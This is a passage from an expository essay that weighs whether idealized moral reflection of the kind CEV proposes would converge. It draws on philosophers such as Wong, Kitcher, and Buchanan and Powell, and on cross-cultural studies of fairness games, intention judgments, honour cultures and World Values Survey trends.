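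Gowans also questions the limit that Wong bases on selfishness. Mahayana Buddhists believe that everyone can use disciplines such as meditation to overcome self-interest completely and live for the good of all beings. If they are right, some people's idealized selves might not need a norm of reciprocity. This matters for CEV because limits based on people as they are now may not apply to the people they wish they were. The limit based on upbringing looks safer, since even people who overcome self-interest were once infants who had to be raised.

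If Wong is right, idealized people would agree to return good for good, to protect the relationships in which children grow up, and to look for ways to live with rival moralities. They could still disagree about how to rank the values they share.

### Kitcher's social technology

Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), is more concerned with how moralities change. The "ethical project" is his name for the long human effort to propose, negotiate, reform and enforce norms. He thinks it began because early humans cared about one another enough to live together but not reliably enough to do so in peace. People quarreled when others ignored their needs. Kitcher calls these lapses *altruism failures* and holds that people developed rules to remedy them, so that a hunter who did not feel like sharing would share anyway.

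Ethics is therefore a social technology, comparable to boat-building. People have improved boats for thousands of years without a perfect boat to aim at, because they could tell when a boat leaked. A group can likewise improve its rules by addressing problems that the present rules handle badly, so ethics can progress without a fixed goal. Each solution can create new problems, as when a rule that assigns fishing places leads to disputes about boundaries, so ethics acquires further functions over time. Kitcher defines a true moral belief as one that would last indefinitely through progressive changes.

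Idealization could look for shared limits by following many possible series of improvements and identifying the rules that survive in all of them, which might include a rule against killing one's neighbours. It would leave open any matter on which one series kept a rule and another dropped it. For example, two fishing villages could each settle their worst quarrels and still divide the catch differently.

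Whether the surviving rules would protect outsiders depends on what ethics is for. Allen Buchanan argues in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* that Kitcher sometimes treats the function of ethics as remedying altruism failures in order to avoid the social harm they cause, and sometimes as simply remedying them. These two functions can have opposite implications. A group that neglects a strong man can expect trouble from him, but it might neglect a helpless man without being harmed itself, so only the second function gives it a reason to care for the helpless man.

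Kitcher argues for a cosmopolitan ethics partly on the grounds that neglecting the world's poor has become dangerous, because they increasingly have the technology to retaliate violently. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), answer that the harms of global inequality fall mainly on the poor, and that exploited people often can't make life unpleasant enough for their exploiters to force a change. As they read Kitcher, rights for severely disabled people would not count as progress, since those rights neither bring in useful partners nor prevent trouble. A defender of Kitcher could say that ethics, like other technologies, may outgrow its first use and now serve people it once ignored. But the defender would then have to explain why this change is an improvement without appealing to the social trouble it prevents.

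Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that the kind of long-term moral progress Kitcher needs is likely. If societies repeatedly abandon their improvements, it is hard to say which beliefs would last indefinitely, or whether their survival would reflect anything more than favourable circumstances.

### Safety and threat

Buchanan and Powell propose an explanation for why improvements are lost. They focus mainly on *inclusive* morality, which they define as one that does not restrict moral standing by race, nationality, species or other group membership, or make outsiders' standing depend on their usefulness. An *exclusive* morality imposes such restrictions. Many writers have concluded from evolution that humans are built for exclusive morality.

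Buchanan and Powell compare exclusive morality with the armour of the water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour uses energy and slows the animal down, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. They propose that the equivalent cues for humans are signs that outsiders bring disease, violence, exploitation or competition for scarce resources. Hostility has drawbacks too, since it rules out trade, marriage and alliances with neighbours. Early humans sometimes faced dangerous outsiders and sometimes useful ones, so those who could respond either way had an advantage. Buchanan and Powell call this response a toggle but accept that a dial may be a better comparison, because moralities can be more or less inclusive.

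Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to become widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life. Safety makes inclusive morality possible but does not guarantee it. British campaigners against slavery worked in a society that was richer and more secure than before, but they also depended on printing, widespread literacy and public lectures by freed slaves. Norms can also outlast the conditions that produced them. They cite the honour culture of the American South, which suited herders in lawless country and persisted long after the law was established.

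People respond to the threats they believe in, whether or not these are real, so leaders can get people to exclude others by spreading fear. Buchanan and Powell describe a teachers' manual from Nazi Germany that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. The same schools taught children that Jews were dangerous and less than human.

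Several findings fit the theory. Ethnocentric attitudes are more common where infectious disease is more common, racist behaviour increases in severe economic downturns, and people from societies with more market trade offer strangers fairer shares in the ultimatum game. These are largely correlations, and rich, healthy, commercial societies differ from others in many ways. Buchanan and Powell also concede that nobody knows exactly how a threat affects a person's moral development. The findings are better evidence that insecurity makes people less inclusive than that a specific evolved switch exists. This is not a problem for Buchanan and Powell's case against pessimism, which requires only that moral responses be flexible.

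The theory suggests that people who reflected in safety would tend to agree that all human beings have the same basic moral status, and perhaps that animals have some standing too. This agreement would not require them to be impartial. A mother can believe that her neighbour's child has the same basic rights as her own and still spend her savings on her own. Buchanan and Powell report that favouritism towards one's own group varies less between cultures than hostility to outsiders does, so safety may end the hostility but leave the favouritism. They also say that more inclusion is not always better and that special ties must receive their due, though how much is due remains an open question.

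Safety alone would not determine what people conclude. Buchanan and Powell give a large role to *open-ended normativity*, the ability to examine one's norms, revise them and act on the revision. In his review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Gibbard finds their general thesis highly plausible but asks which way norms will change when people examine them, since some revisions would make things worse. He suspects that much of the answer lies in how strongly people are moved by asking how it would feel to be treated the same way, and he wants to know why they are open to that question in some conditions and not in others. Predicting the result of ideal reflection would also require knowing this.

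### Disagreement about what morality is for

These accounts depend on disputed claims about the function or origin of morality. Braddock and Rosenberg think morality began well before the altruism failures that Kitcher dates to about 50,000 years ago. If so, it didn't begin as a remedy for them. Buchanan and Powell note that some scholars regard moral norms as a by-product of a general tendency to follow norms, so morality itself may have no evolved function. They also stress that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its past and implies nothing about its present use. They think no theory based on cooperation within groups can explain why many people now believe they owe something to animals.

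The function assigned to morality affects which moralities count as acceptable. In a caste society, everyone might perform an inherited task with few disputes while the lowest caste lives in misery. This society's morality succeeds if morality exists only to sustain cooperation, but fails if morality must also help individuals flourish, as Wong believes. On Kitcher's account, the verdict may depend on whether misery that causes no unrest counts as a failure that ethics should remedy.

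Wong could reply that he does not need history to prove the function. He could ask instead whether people who understood the alternatives would accept a morality that left some of them miserable, and the lowest caste presumably would not. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that reflective people would value flourishing, so flourishing can't serve as independent evidence of what they would agree on. The dispute matters less for some norms, since a morality that let neighbours kill one another at will would fail on any of these accounts.

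### Why reflect in safety?

If people are inclusive when they are safe and exclusive when they are threatened, the conditions chosen for ideal reflection largely determine its result. Buchanan and Powell's theory does not imply that the inclusive response is more natural. Similarly, a water flea without armour is no truer to its nature than one with it, and is likely to die in water full of predators.

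Defenders of reflection under safe conditions can point out that many perceived threats are false. People who knew more would not believe that a minority spreads plague, and CEV already requires knowing more. Buchanan and Powell also associate exclusive attitudes with dogmatism, closed-mindedness and fear of uncertainty, and frightened people may reason badly. On this view, people need calm, as they need sobriety, to think well, whatever they conclude.

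Both replies have force, but neither covers a real threat. Suppose raiders do attack a village every autumn. Villagers with perfect knowledge would still know the raiders were coming, and might calmly decide to trust no strangers. An extrapolation could be based on what they would want if the raids had never happened, but the result might be useless or dangerous in the world they live in. It could instead be based on what rule they would want for each situation, such as welcoming strangers in peace and guarding against them in war. People raised in safety and people raised in danger may be able to agree on such a rule, though they would still have to agree on how much exclusion a given level of danger justifies.

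Preferring safe conditions because they produce better values would be circular. Gibbard observes that Buchanan and Powell treat inclusion as mostly an improvement, a moral judgment that their theory of threat does not establish. Many people share that judgment, but someone who thinks loyalty to one's own people comes first could see safety as the condition that distorts values, because it lets people forget whom they depend on.

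### A brother and a family of strangers

Another objection is that limits as wide as these give little guidance when people are in conflict. For example, a fisher has one sack of dried fish to spare after a poor season. Without it, his brother will have to sell his boat, and a refugee family from another lake will probably starve.

Wong's limits require the fisher's morality to give weight to family ties, but they don't specify how much. One adequate morality might require him to help his brother unless the strangers would die, and another might require it even then. Unless the second breaks some further limit, Wong would have to accept that both could be true, each for the people who live by it.

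On Kitcher's account, neglecting either the brother or the refugees looks like an altruism failure. If ethics aims to avoid the social costs of such failures, the brother has the stronger claim, because a family feud could divide the village, whereas the refugees are too weak to cause trouble. If it aims to remedy the failures themselves, the refugees' greater need counts in their favour.

Buchanan and Powell would not let the fisher refuse the refugees on the grounds that they belong to another people or can never repay him. He may still think he owes his brother something special, and Buchanan and Powell do not say when that obligation outweighs a stranger's life. They would also want to know whether he fears the refugees, and whether someone has encouraged that fear. So they disagree with Wong about communities whose settled priorities deny strangers equal basic status. Wong could count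 such a community's morality as true if it stayed within his limits, while Buchanan and Powell would see it as a failure of inclusion.

The limits do provide some guidance, since they rule out a morality that forbids the fisher ever to favour his brother, or one that permits him to rob the refugees for sport. Wong can also appeal to his norm of accommodation, under which people whose acceptable moralities conflict should learn from one another, compromise where possible, and try to settle differences without destroying their relationship. The fisher could divide the sack, which would keep the refugees alive and delay the sale of the boat.

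Compromise is harder over the dam, which would bring the villagers a gain of 300 units and the people downstream a loss of 400. If the units are sacks of grain, the villagers could not make up the loss even by handing over their whole gain. A rule of full compensation would therefore stop the dam, and villagers who give outsiders less weight could reject the rule for that reason. A norm of accommodation requires both sides to keep the peace and look for an agreement, but it does not determine which side should give way.

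## How moral norms differ between societies

The dam is an invented case, so it can't show how often real peoples disagree in this way. Idealized people would start with a lot of common ground if societies hold much the same norms and differ only in emphasis, and with less if societies differ in the standards by which people judge one another. The cause of the differences also matters. Differences that follow present conditions (the ecological reading) could disappear under ideal conditions, but differences inherited from ancestors (the historical reading) might not.

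### Dividing money in fifteen societies

Until the mid-1990s, experiments suggested that people everywhere had similar ideas of a fair division. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, both get nothing. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played it in much the same way, and average offers in industrialized societies were usually between 40% and 50%. Henrich then ran the game with the Machiguenga, small-scale slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26%, compared with 48% among students in Los Angeles who were given the same instructions.

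Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers to find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual. The 564 pairs played once, anonymously, and in most places divided about a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from 25% of the sum among the Quichua of Ecuador to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

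Responders differed just as much. The Machiguenga refused only one offer, although more than three-quarters of their offers were below 30%. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above 50% about as often as offers below 50%.

People did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any society, although a purely selfish player would do so if they expected their partner to accept anything. Henrich and colleagues also used how often responders in a society refused each amount to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer there the most. The average offer was higher than this estimate in every society where they could make one, but the difference was clear in only about half of them.

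Proposers in the ultimatum game may make generous offers out of caution, because they don't know whether a low offer would be refused. The dictator game removes this motive because the other player can't refuse. Hadza proposers gave 20% in the dictator game and 33% in the ultimatum game, the Orma of Kenya gave 31% and 44%, and the Tsimane of Bolivia gave 32% and 37%. So fear of refusal explains part of the offers, most of all among the Hadza. But few people in any of the three societies gave nothing in the dictator game, which is the most common choice among students.

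Players seem to have treated the games like familiar situations. A Lamalera crew that brings in a whale divides it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, and most Lamalera proposers split the money equally. Successful Aché hunters in Paraguay leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and 79% of Aché proposers offered half or 40%. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, so people have a reason to refuse one. The Hadza share meat but complain about it, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak their meat into camp.

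These parallels make the variation harder to interpret. A whale hunter and a Hadza forager who offer different amounts may hold different values, or they may have interpreted the same unfamiliar game through different parts of their lives. In the second case, they could agree once they saw that the game was neither sharing a whale nor giving a gift. The games show that people bring different rules to the same situation, but not how strongly they would defend those rules if questioned.

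Most of the variation in individual offers was within societies, since a proposer's group accounted for only about 12% of the total. But age, sex, schooling and wealth predicted even less, and had no consistent effect once the researchers controlled for group.

### Markets, neighbours and the ultimatum game

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on two features of economic life, and the two rankings together explained 47% of the variation between societies in average offers. The first feature was the payoff to cooperation, meaning how much people's livelihood depended on working with others outside the close family. The second was market integration, a combined measure of trade, settlement size and political complexity. To rank the societies, the field researchers stood in a line and changed places with their neighbours until everyone agreed on the order.

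Their fitted equation for the average offer is

0.261 + 0.021 × (payoff to cooperation) + 0.012 × (market integration)

The Machiguenga, who work mostly as separate families, scored 1 and 4.5, so the equation predicts 34%. Lamalera, where large crews hunt whales and trade the meat, scored 7 and 9, which gives 52%. The actual figures were 26% and 58%, further apart than predicted but in the expected order.

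This supports the ecological reading, though not strongly. The rankings depended on the judgment of people who knew the societies well, and there were few societies to compare. The researchers also could not tell which way the influence ran, since people who are already fair to strangers may find it easier to trade with them.

Comparisons between neighbours give a closer test, but their results conflict. The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo in Ecuador live side by side and often marry one another. Their scores are nearly identical, so the equation predicts about 31% for both. But the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%, even though the researcher paired players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. In Chile, Mapuche farmers gave 33% of their money to a common fund, while their non-Mapuche neighbours gave 58%, although the two groups had lived together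 and intermarried for more than a century. The historical reading predicts differences like these.

The Torguud and the Kazakhs of Mongolia herd in the same landscape. They have very different cultures and histories but made almost the same average offers in the ultimatum game, 35% and 36%. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40%, compared with 27% in smaller camps, although people move freely between camps. Among the Sangu of Tanzania, farmers refused 5 of 20 offers and herders refused only 1 of 20, although many Sangu switch between farming and herding during their lives. These cases suggest that people can adjust quickly to their circumstances, but some of the groups had only 10 or 20 pairs of players.

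In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues (2010) studied the question again with 15 populations and a less subjective measure of market integration, the share of a household's food energy that it bought rather than produced. People in communities that bought more of their food made more equal offers. Followers of a world religion (Christianity or Islam) also made more equal offers, but only in some of the games. People in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers.

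Market trade favours the ecological reading because it is a present condition. People mostly inherit a world religion, even if their grandparents adopted it recently, but it also spreads along the same routes as trade, missionaries and schools. The association with religion could therefore support either reading.

### Whether intentions matter

People who disagree about how much to share could still judge one another in the same way. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, looked for a deeper difference, in how people judge wrongs. Psychologists working in industrialized countries had concluded that people everywhere judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than an accidental one. The researchers tested this with 322 people from eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles, and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa.

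Each participant heard four short stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another's bag or broke a food taboo. The person acted on purpose in some versions and by accident in others. Other versions did not state the intention but gave the person a motive for or against the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

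Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. This increase was twentyfold for theft, sevenfold for poisoning, and only 1.5-fold for breaking the food taboo.

Societies varied widely around the average. Intention made the most difference to moral judgments in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall difference among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji. It had little or no effect on how the Himba, the Hadza or the Yasawans judged theft and poisoning, the acts participants thought did victims the most harm. Societies differed least over the food taboo, because intention mattered little to it anywhere. Researchers had expected societies to disagree about intention mainly over matters of purity, such as food taboos.

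Barrett and colleagues also gave the participants stories in which someone struck another person but had an excuse. Nearly every society excused a person who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit someone blocking the way to a bucket needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes, such as breaking up a playful scuffle that looked like a real fight, were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but no excuse in Yasawa.

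In another story, the attacker sincerely believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy, although his community disagreed. No society treated this belief as an excuse. The researchers suggest that people nearly everywhere may hold at least a weak form of moral objectivism, the view that moral questions have right answers whatever a particular person thinks. If so, people are unlikely to accept "those are simply our values" as the end of an argument. But the story concerned one man at odds with his own community, and people might be more lenient toward a stranger who followed his community's custom.

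The results on intention matter to CEV because they concern standards of judgment. Better information about the case would not remove the disagreement, since participants were told in many of the stories whether the act was deliberate. A Yasawan and a Californian could know the same facts about a poisoned well and still disagree about how much the poisoner's intention should affect blame.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the results support this. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a 2016 exchange on the research website Cognition and Culture, he questioned whether words such as "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing in every culture. The Yasawans had judged almost every act equally mildly, and Sperber thought they might have considered it proper to point to the middle of the scale. He also noted that Yasawans find it more acceptable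 to steal from tourist resorts than from people they know, while the theft in the story was between strangers.

Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. He explained that he and his colleagues had chosen to collect comparable data from many societies, even though this meant understanding each one less well. Another participant in the exchange, Thom Scott-Phillips, pointed out that Barrett's admission about interpretation weakens the main finding, because different answers to a question don't by themselves show different moral judgments.

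The Yasawans judged self-defence and necessity more leniently than other attacks, which weighs against the idea that they always pointed to the middle of the scale. They distinguished between cases when the circumstances were visible to everyone. People in that part of the Pacific often have norms against speculating about what goes on in other people's minds. This could explain why they considered visible circumstances, such as a fire, but not motives.

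In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe moved towards a less dramatic interpretation, arguing that no society simply ignores states of mind. They thought that whether intention matters depends on the context and on why the judgment is being made, and that cultures differ in how they treat particular contexts. Even Californians fine a driver who didn't know he was speeding. A village that mainly wants to compensate the victims of a poisoning might give little weight to the poisoner's intention, while a court deciding whether to imprison him would give it a lot. The village and the court could then share a principle about when intention matters and apply it to different tasks.

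Barrett and colleagues did not design their study to identify causes. Intention may matter more in large societies because strangers settle disputes by explicit rules of evidence. In societies where a whole kin group answers for its members' wrongs, one member's state of mind may matter less. The researchers also allow that the differences could be accidents of history with no function.

### How children come to differ

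*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with children and adults in eight populations, in which videos recommended a generous or a selfish choice. The results are evidence against the idea that children in different societies start out with different moral tendencies. If they did, the differences between adults would be hard to explain by either conditions or culture.

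Neuroscience News' *New study on sharing shows social norms play a role* reports that children under seven mostly made the selfish choice, wherever they lived. Children's choices began to differ between societies when they were about eight to twelve. At about the same age, children in all eight societies began to respond more strongly to being told which choice was right.

House's group found a similar pattern in punishment. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), they tested 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The children began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood, and this tendency developed similarly in all six societies.

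Humans share this psychology, but it isn't the kind Yudkowsky relied on to produce agreement, because it leads children in different places to become different kinds of adults. The study did not follow the same children over time, so it can't show how much any one child changed.

House and Joan Silk write in *How to become good* that what others in a society thought correct predicted adults' choices independently of the adults' own opinions. Some people, then, were following their neighbours' standard as well as their own. The result of extrapolating a person's values could therefore depend on whether the extrapolation includes the neighbours, because somebody who shares only to meet their expectations might stop sharing without them.

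### What nearly every society praises

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from ethnographic records. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched records from 60 societies for passages that showed how people judged the kinds of behaviour on their list of seven cooperative values, which the case for convergence relies on. People regarded the cooperative behaviour as good in 961 of 962 cases. Most of the values appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

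The only exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where, according to the ethnographer, people admired a man who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. Chuuk is less of an exception than it seems, because bravery and respect for property are both on the list, and in this case people valued bravery more.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies in *Moral Universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each value and had a computer count them in descriptions of another 196 societies. Again most of the values appeared in most societies, across all regions, with small differences by region and by how people made a living. They checked the method against the hand-coded records of the original 60 societies. But a word count shows only that a subject comes up in accounts of a people's morals, so it is weaker evidence of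 what the people approved of than hand coding is.

Both studies support the view that societies recognize the same seven values, but neither tested how societies rank those values when they conflict. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and real priorities are more complicated than a fixed ranking, because a small theft may matter less than a serious betrayal while a large theft may matter more. The studies also did not test how far societies apply each value to outsiders.

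*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, provides some evidence about conflicts between goods. The researchers asked whether someone may sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In every country, people were most willing to accept diverting the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person, and least willing to accept pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. But the share of people who accepted each act varied considerably between countries. This pattern is close to what we would expect if moralities share certain limits and more than one is acceptable. However, the participants were volunteers with internet access, and were probably more alike across countries than the general populations are.

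### Threat, kinship and the strictness of norms

Finding similar norms in societies with similar conditions doesn't show that the conditions caused the norms. Neighbouring peoples often live in the same climate, speak related languages and copy one another, so any of these could explain the similarity. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the nineteenth century.

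*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), by the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues, compares how strict norms are in 33 countries. A *tight* culture has strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them, and a *loose* one has weaker norms and more tolerance. The researchers asked 6,823 people questions such as whether their country had many norms that people were supposed to follow. Pakistan had the highest tightness score, 12.3, and Ukraine the lowest, 1.6. Countries tended to be tighter if they had a history of dense population, food shortages, natural disasters, disease or threats from neighbours.

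The explanation is that a group in danger has to act together quickly and can tolerate little deviance. This favours the ecological reading, and resembles Buchanan and Powell's claim that threat makes people more exclusive. But some of the threats were centuries old, and population density in the year 1500 was one of the strongest predictors of strictness. If people today are strict because their ancestors lived close together, they have inherited a response to a condition they may no longer face. Israel also scored only 3.1 despite repeated wars, so threat alone does not determine strictness.

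In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Scott Claessens, Thanos Kyritsis and Quentin Atkinson (2023) repeated 12 published analyses of differences between countries, allowing for how near the countries were to each other and how similar their languages were. In half of the analyses, the data were then compatible with no relationship. A correlation across 33 countries therefore deserves caution, because the countries are not independent of one another (Galton's problem).

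In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), the economist Benjamin Enke studied how morals vary with family structure. He used records of pre-industrial societies to measure how tightly extended kin were bound together, for example by living in large joint households or in clans, and compared the morals of these societies and of their modern descendants. Where kinship was tight, people emphasized loyalty to the group, took revenge for wrongs, felt shame before others and cared about purity. Where it was loose, they put more weight on rules that apply to everyone, felt guilt even when nobody knew what they had done, and were more willing to punish wrongs done to strangers.

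Enke argues that both sets of traits keep people honest, but in different circumstances. Shame and revenge can control a cheat who will meet his cousins every day. They do less to control a trader who will never see his customer again, but guilt and general rules can. The theory explains the traits by their function, which suits the ecological reading, but much of the evidence concerns inheritance. People who lived in the same country but descended from societies with different kinship systems still differed in the predicted direction, although they shared laws, markets and schools.

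On this account, moral traits depend on one another. A person who had thought longer might give up revenge as wasteful, but in a society without courts or strong feelings of guilt, something else would have to deter cheating among his relatives. Idealization that changes one trait at a time could produce a morality that no group could live by. Enke's findings also suggest that impartial norms usually accompany one kind of social life, which makes it seem less likely that all societies would arrive at them. But the findings don't show that people with close kin ties would reject impartiality after reflection.

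### Ecology against ancestry

Sarah Mathew and Charles Perreault (2015) compared the influence of environment and cultural history in *Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies indicates that social learning is the main mode of human adaptation*. Their data described 172 Native American peoples of western North America at the time of European contact, including their tools, food, marriage, politics and rituals. They estimated how well a people's environment and cultural history each predicted each trait, using relationships between languages to trace common ancestry. Two peoples whose languages descend from one parent language probably inherited customs from the same ancestors, even if one later moved to the desert and the other to the coast.

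Cultural history usually had the larger effect, and some of its influence appeared to last for thousands of years. This is the best large-scale evidence for the historical reading. However, most of the traits were not moral norms, so the result supports the claim about morals only if people pass on morals in much the same way as other customs. *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies* (Mary Towner, Mark Grote and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) criticized the statistics, and Mathew and Perreault defended their conclusion in a reply.

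*Local convergence of behavior across species* (Barsbai, Lukas and Pondorfer, 2021) found strong effects of the environment by comparing 339 foraging populations with the mammals and birds living in the same places. Where more of the local species behaved in a certain way, people tended to do the same, in matters such as diet, movement, mating and group size. For example, foragers were more likely to store food or move with the seasons where other species did. Local conditions are the most likely explanation, because animals do not inherit human customs and people rarely learn customs such as marriage arrangements from animals.

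The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Suppose the environment sets a range, so that people in a poor desert live in bands of 20 to 60, and each people's tradition determines the size within that range. A comparison between deserts and rich coasts would show a large effect of environment, while a comparison among desert peoples would show mainly the effect of history. Norms inherited from ancestors can also be old adaptations. A people that moved from the coast to the desert 300 years ago may still have norms that suited the coast, and Mathew and Perreault's analysis would count these as history although the coastal environment had shaped them.

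The behaviours in the study of animals and foragers also have little to do with moral judgment. The environment can explain why families scatter in the dry season without explaining whom they think it is wrong to rob. The evidence for the ecological explanation is therefore stronger for people's way of life than for their moral views.

### Honour among the descendants of herders

The clearest way to test whether past conditions still shape moral norms is to compare people who live in the same conditions now but whose ancestors lived differently. Research on honour comes close to this. In an honour culture, a man must answer an insult or a threat, by violence if necessary, or lose his standing. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that such norms suit herders, because herds are much easier to steal than crops. Where there is no effective law,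 a herder known to strike back at small offences is less likely to lose his animals. Nisbett and Cohen traced the honour norms of the American South partly to settlers from the herding borderlands of Scotland, England and Ireland.

In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested how male students from the northern and southern United States reacted to insults. At the University of Michigan, a man working for the experimenters bumped into each student in a corridor and swore at him. Observers judged that 65% of northerners were more amused than angry, compared with 15% of southerners. In another experiment, levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose much more in insulted southerners than in insulted northerners. These differences appeared even though all the students attended the same university and probably few had cattle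 to protect.

This favours the historical reading, but the students had grown up in different places, and the South differs from the North in more than the origins of its settlers. The samples were also small, and all the students were men at one university. The experiments mostly measured reactions, and a student who reacted angrily might not have defended the rule on reflection.

Yiming Cao, Benjamin Enke and colleagues looked for the same link around the world in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2021). Pre-industrial peoples who relied more on herding told more folktales about violence, punishment and revenge. Groups with a history of herding have more frequent and more severe conflicts today, and in a survey of many countries, the descendants of herders said they were more willing to take revenge. The conflicts might have other causes, since many of these groups live in dry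 regions with weak governments. It is harder for those conditions to explain differences in the survey answers between people of different ancestry who live in the same country.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argued that many findings linking the distant past to the present are less certain than reported, because neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything. Two maps with large patches of high and low values will often match by chance. This objection applies to the global evidence on honour, which is therefore suggestive. The case rests more on the agreement of several methods than on any single one.

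Inherited norms can fade, however, when local conditions no longer support them. In *A History of Violence*, Pauline Grosjean (2014) used the 1790 census to find where Scottish and Scots-Irish settlers lived in the United States, then compared those counties with modern homicide records. In the Deep South, counties that had more of these settlers still had more homicides by white offenders two centuries later. Elsewhere the difference had disappeared. Grosjean argues that the norm the settlers brought with them survived in the Deep South because formal law was weak there, so a reputation for violence remained useful long after they stopped depending on herding.

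## Whether moral views are converging over time

Inherited norms can change, as the settlers' honour code did outside the Deep South, and different societies' norms may be becoming more alike. If they are, a defender of CEV could say that people are already moving slowly towards what they would agree on after ideal reflection. The strength of that argument depends on how societies come to agree.

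### Convergence and diffusion

Societies that reach the same norm separately have converged. When one society's norm spreads to others through conquest, trade or prestige, this is called *diffusion*. Suppose that a people deciding how to divide an inheritance is equally likely to choose equal shares for all the children or everything for the eldest. If eight peoples who had never met all chose equal shares, luck would be a poor explanation, since the chance of all eight doing so is 1 in 256. If one people chose equal shares and then conquered the other seven, the chance is 1 in 2. All eight end up with the same rule either way, but only separate arrival gives us reason to look for something that draws people everywhere to equal shares, such as a common problem, a common psychology or a moral truth.

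Copying is still some evidence of a rule's appeal when the copiers have a choice. If the seven peoples had traded for years with neighbours of both kinds and all adopted equal shares, the rule must have appealed to people who grew up under another one. When a rule spreads by conquest, its spread is mainly evidence of who had the stronger army.

The rules shared by nomadic foragers are a good candidate for convergence, and a very old one. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, points to the foragers whom anthropologists have studied, from the Amazon to the Australian outback. None of these peoples lets one man give orders to another, and all of them require hunters to share the meat of large animals. Most live too far apart to have learned the rules from each other. They may have inherited them from common ancestors, but inheritance alone would not explain why such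 rules tend to break down once a people settles and stores food. Similar living conditions probably keep the rules in place.

Every country has outlawed slavery within about two centuries, but these abolitions are not all independent evidence of moral convergence, because Britain pressed many other countries to give up trading and owning slaves.

### What the World Values Survey shows

Most of the evidence on recent change comes from the World Values Survey, whose researchers have questioned new national samples in each of seven waves since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to argue that economic development changes values in a predictable direction. As countries industrialize, people defer less to religion and tradition. As they move on to services and knowledge work, people worry less about survival and care more about expressing themselves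 and choosing how to live.

Inglehart attributed this to security. People who grow up hungry or in danger put order and money first, while people who have always taken survival for granted care more about freedom. He also thought people form their basic values young, so a society's values change mainly as new generations replace old ones. The theory resembles Buchanan and Powell's claim that safety makes inclusive morality possible. Like Morris's theory of energy, it implies that countries with similar economies should end up with similar values.

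Between 1981 and 2022, 76 countries took part in the survey at least twice, giving answers from 406,185 people, and 40 questions about values appeared in every wave. For 27 of those questions, countries' average answers were further apart in later waves, not closer together as they should be if countries were converging. The typical country also moved away from the world median, though only by about 0.003 per wave on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period.

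That small average hides some large changes. Variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Divergence was greatest on questions of this kind, which set an individual's freedom against the demands of the group. Two pairs of countries show how it came about:

| Question | Countries | Earlier | Later | Gap |
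|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in children? | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 points, then 31 |
| Is divorce justifiable? (0 to 1) | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35, then 0.59 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20, then 0.30 |
| Is responsibility an important quality in children? | Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | 34 points, then 5 |

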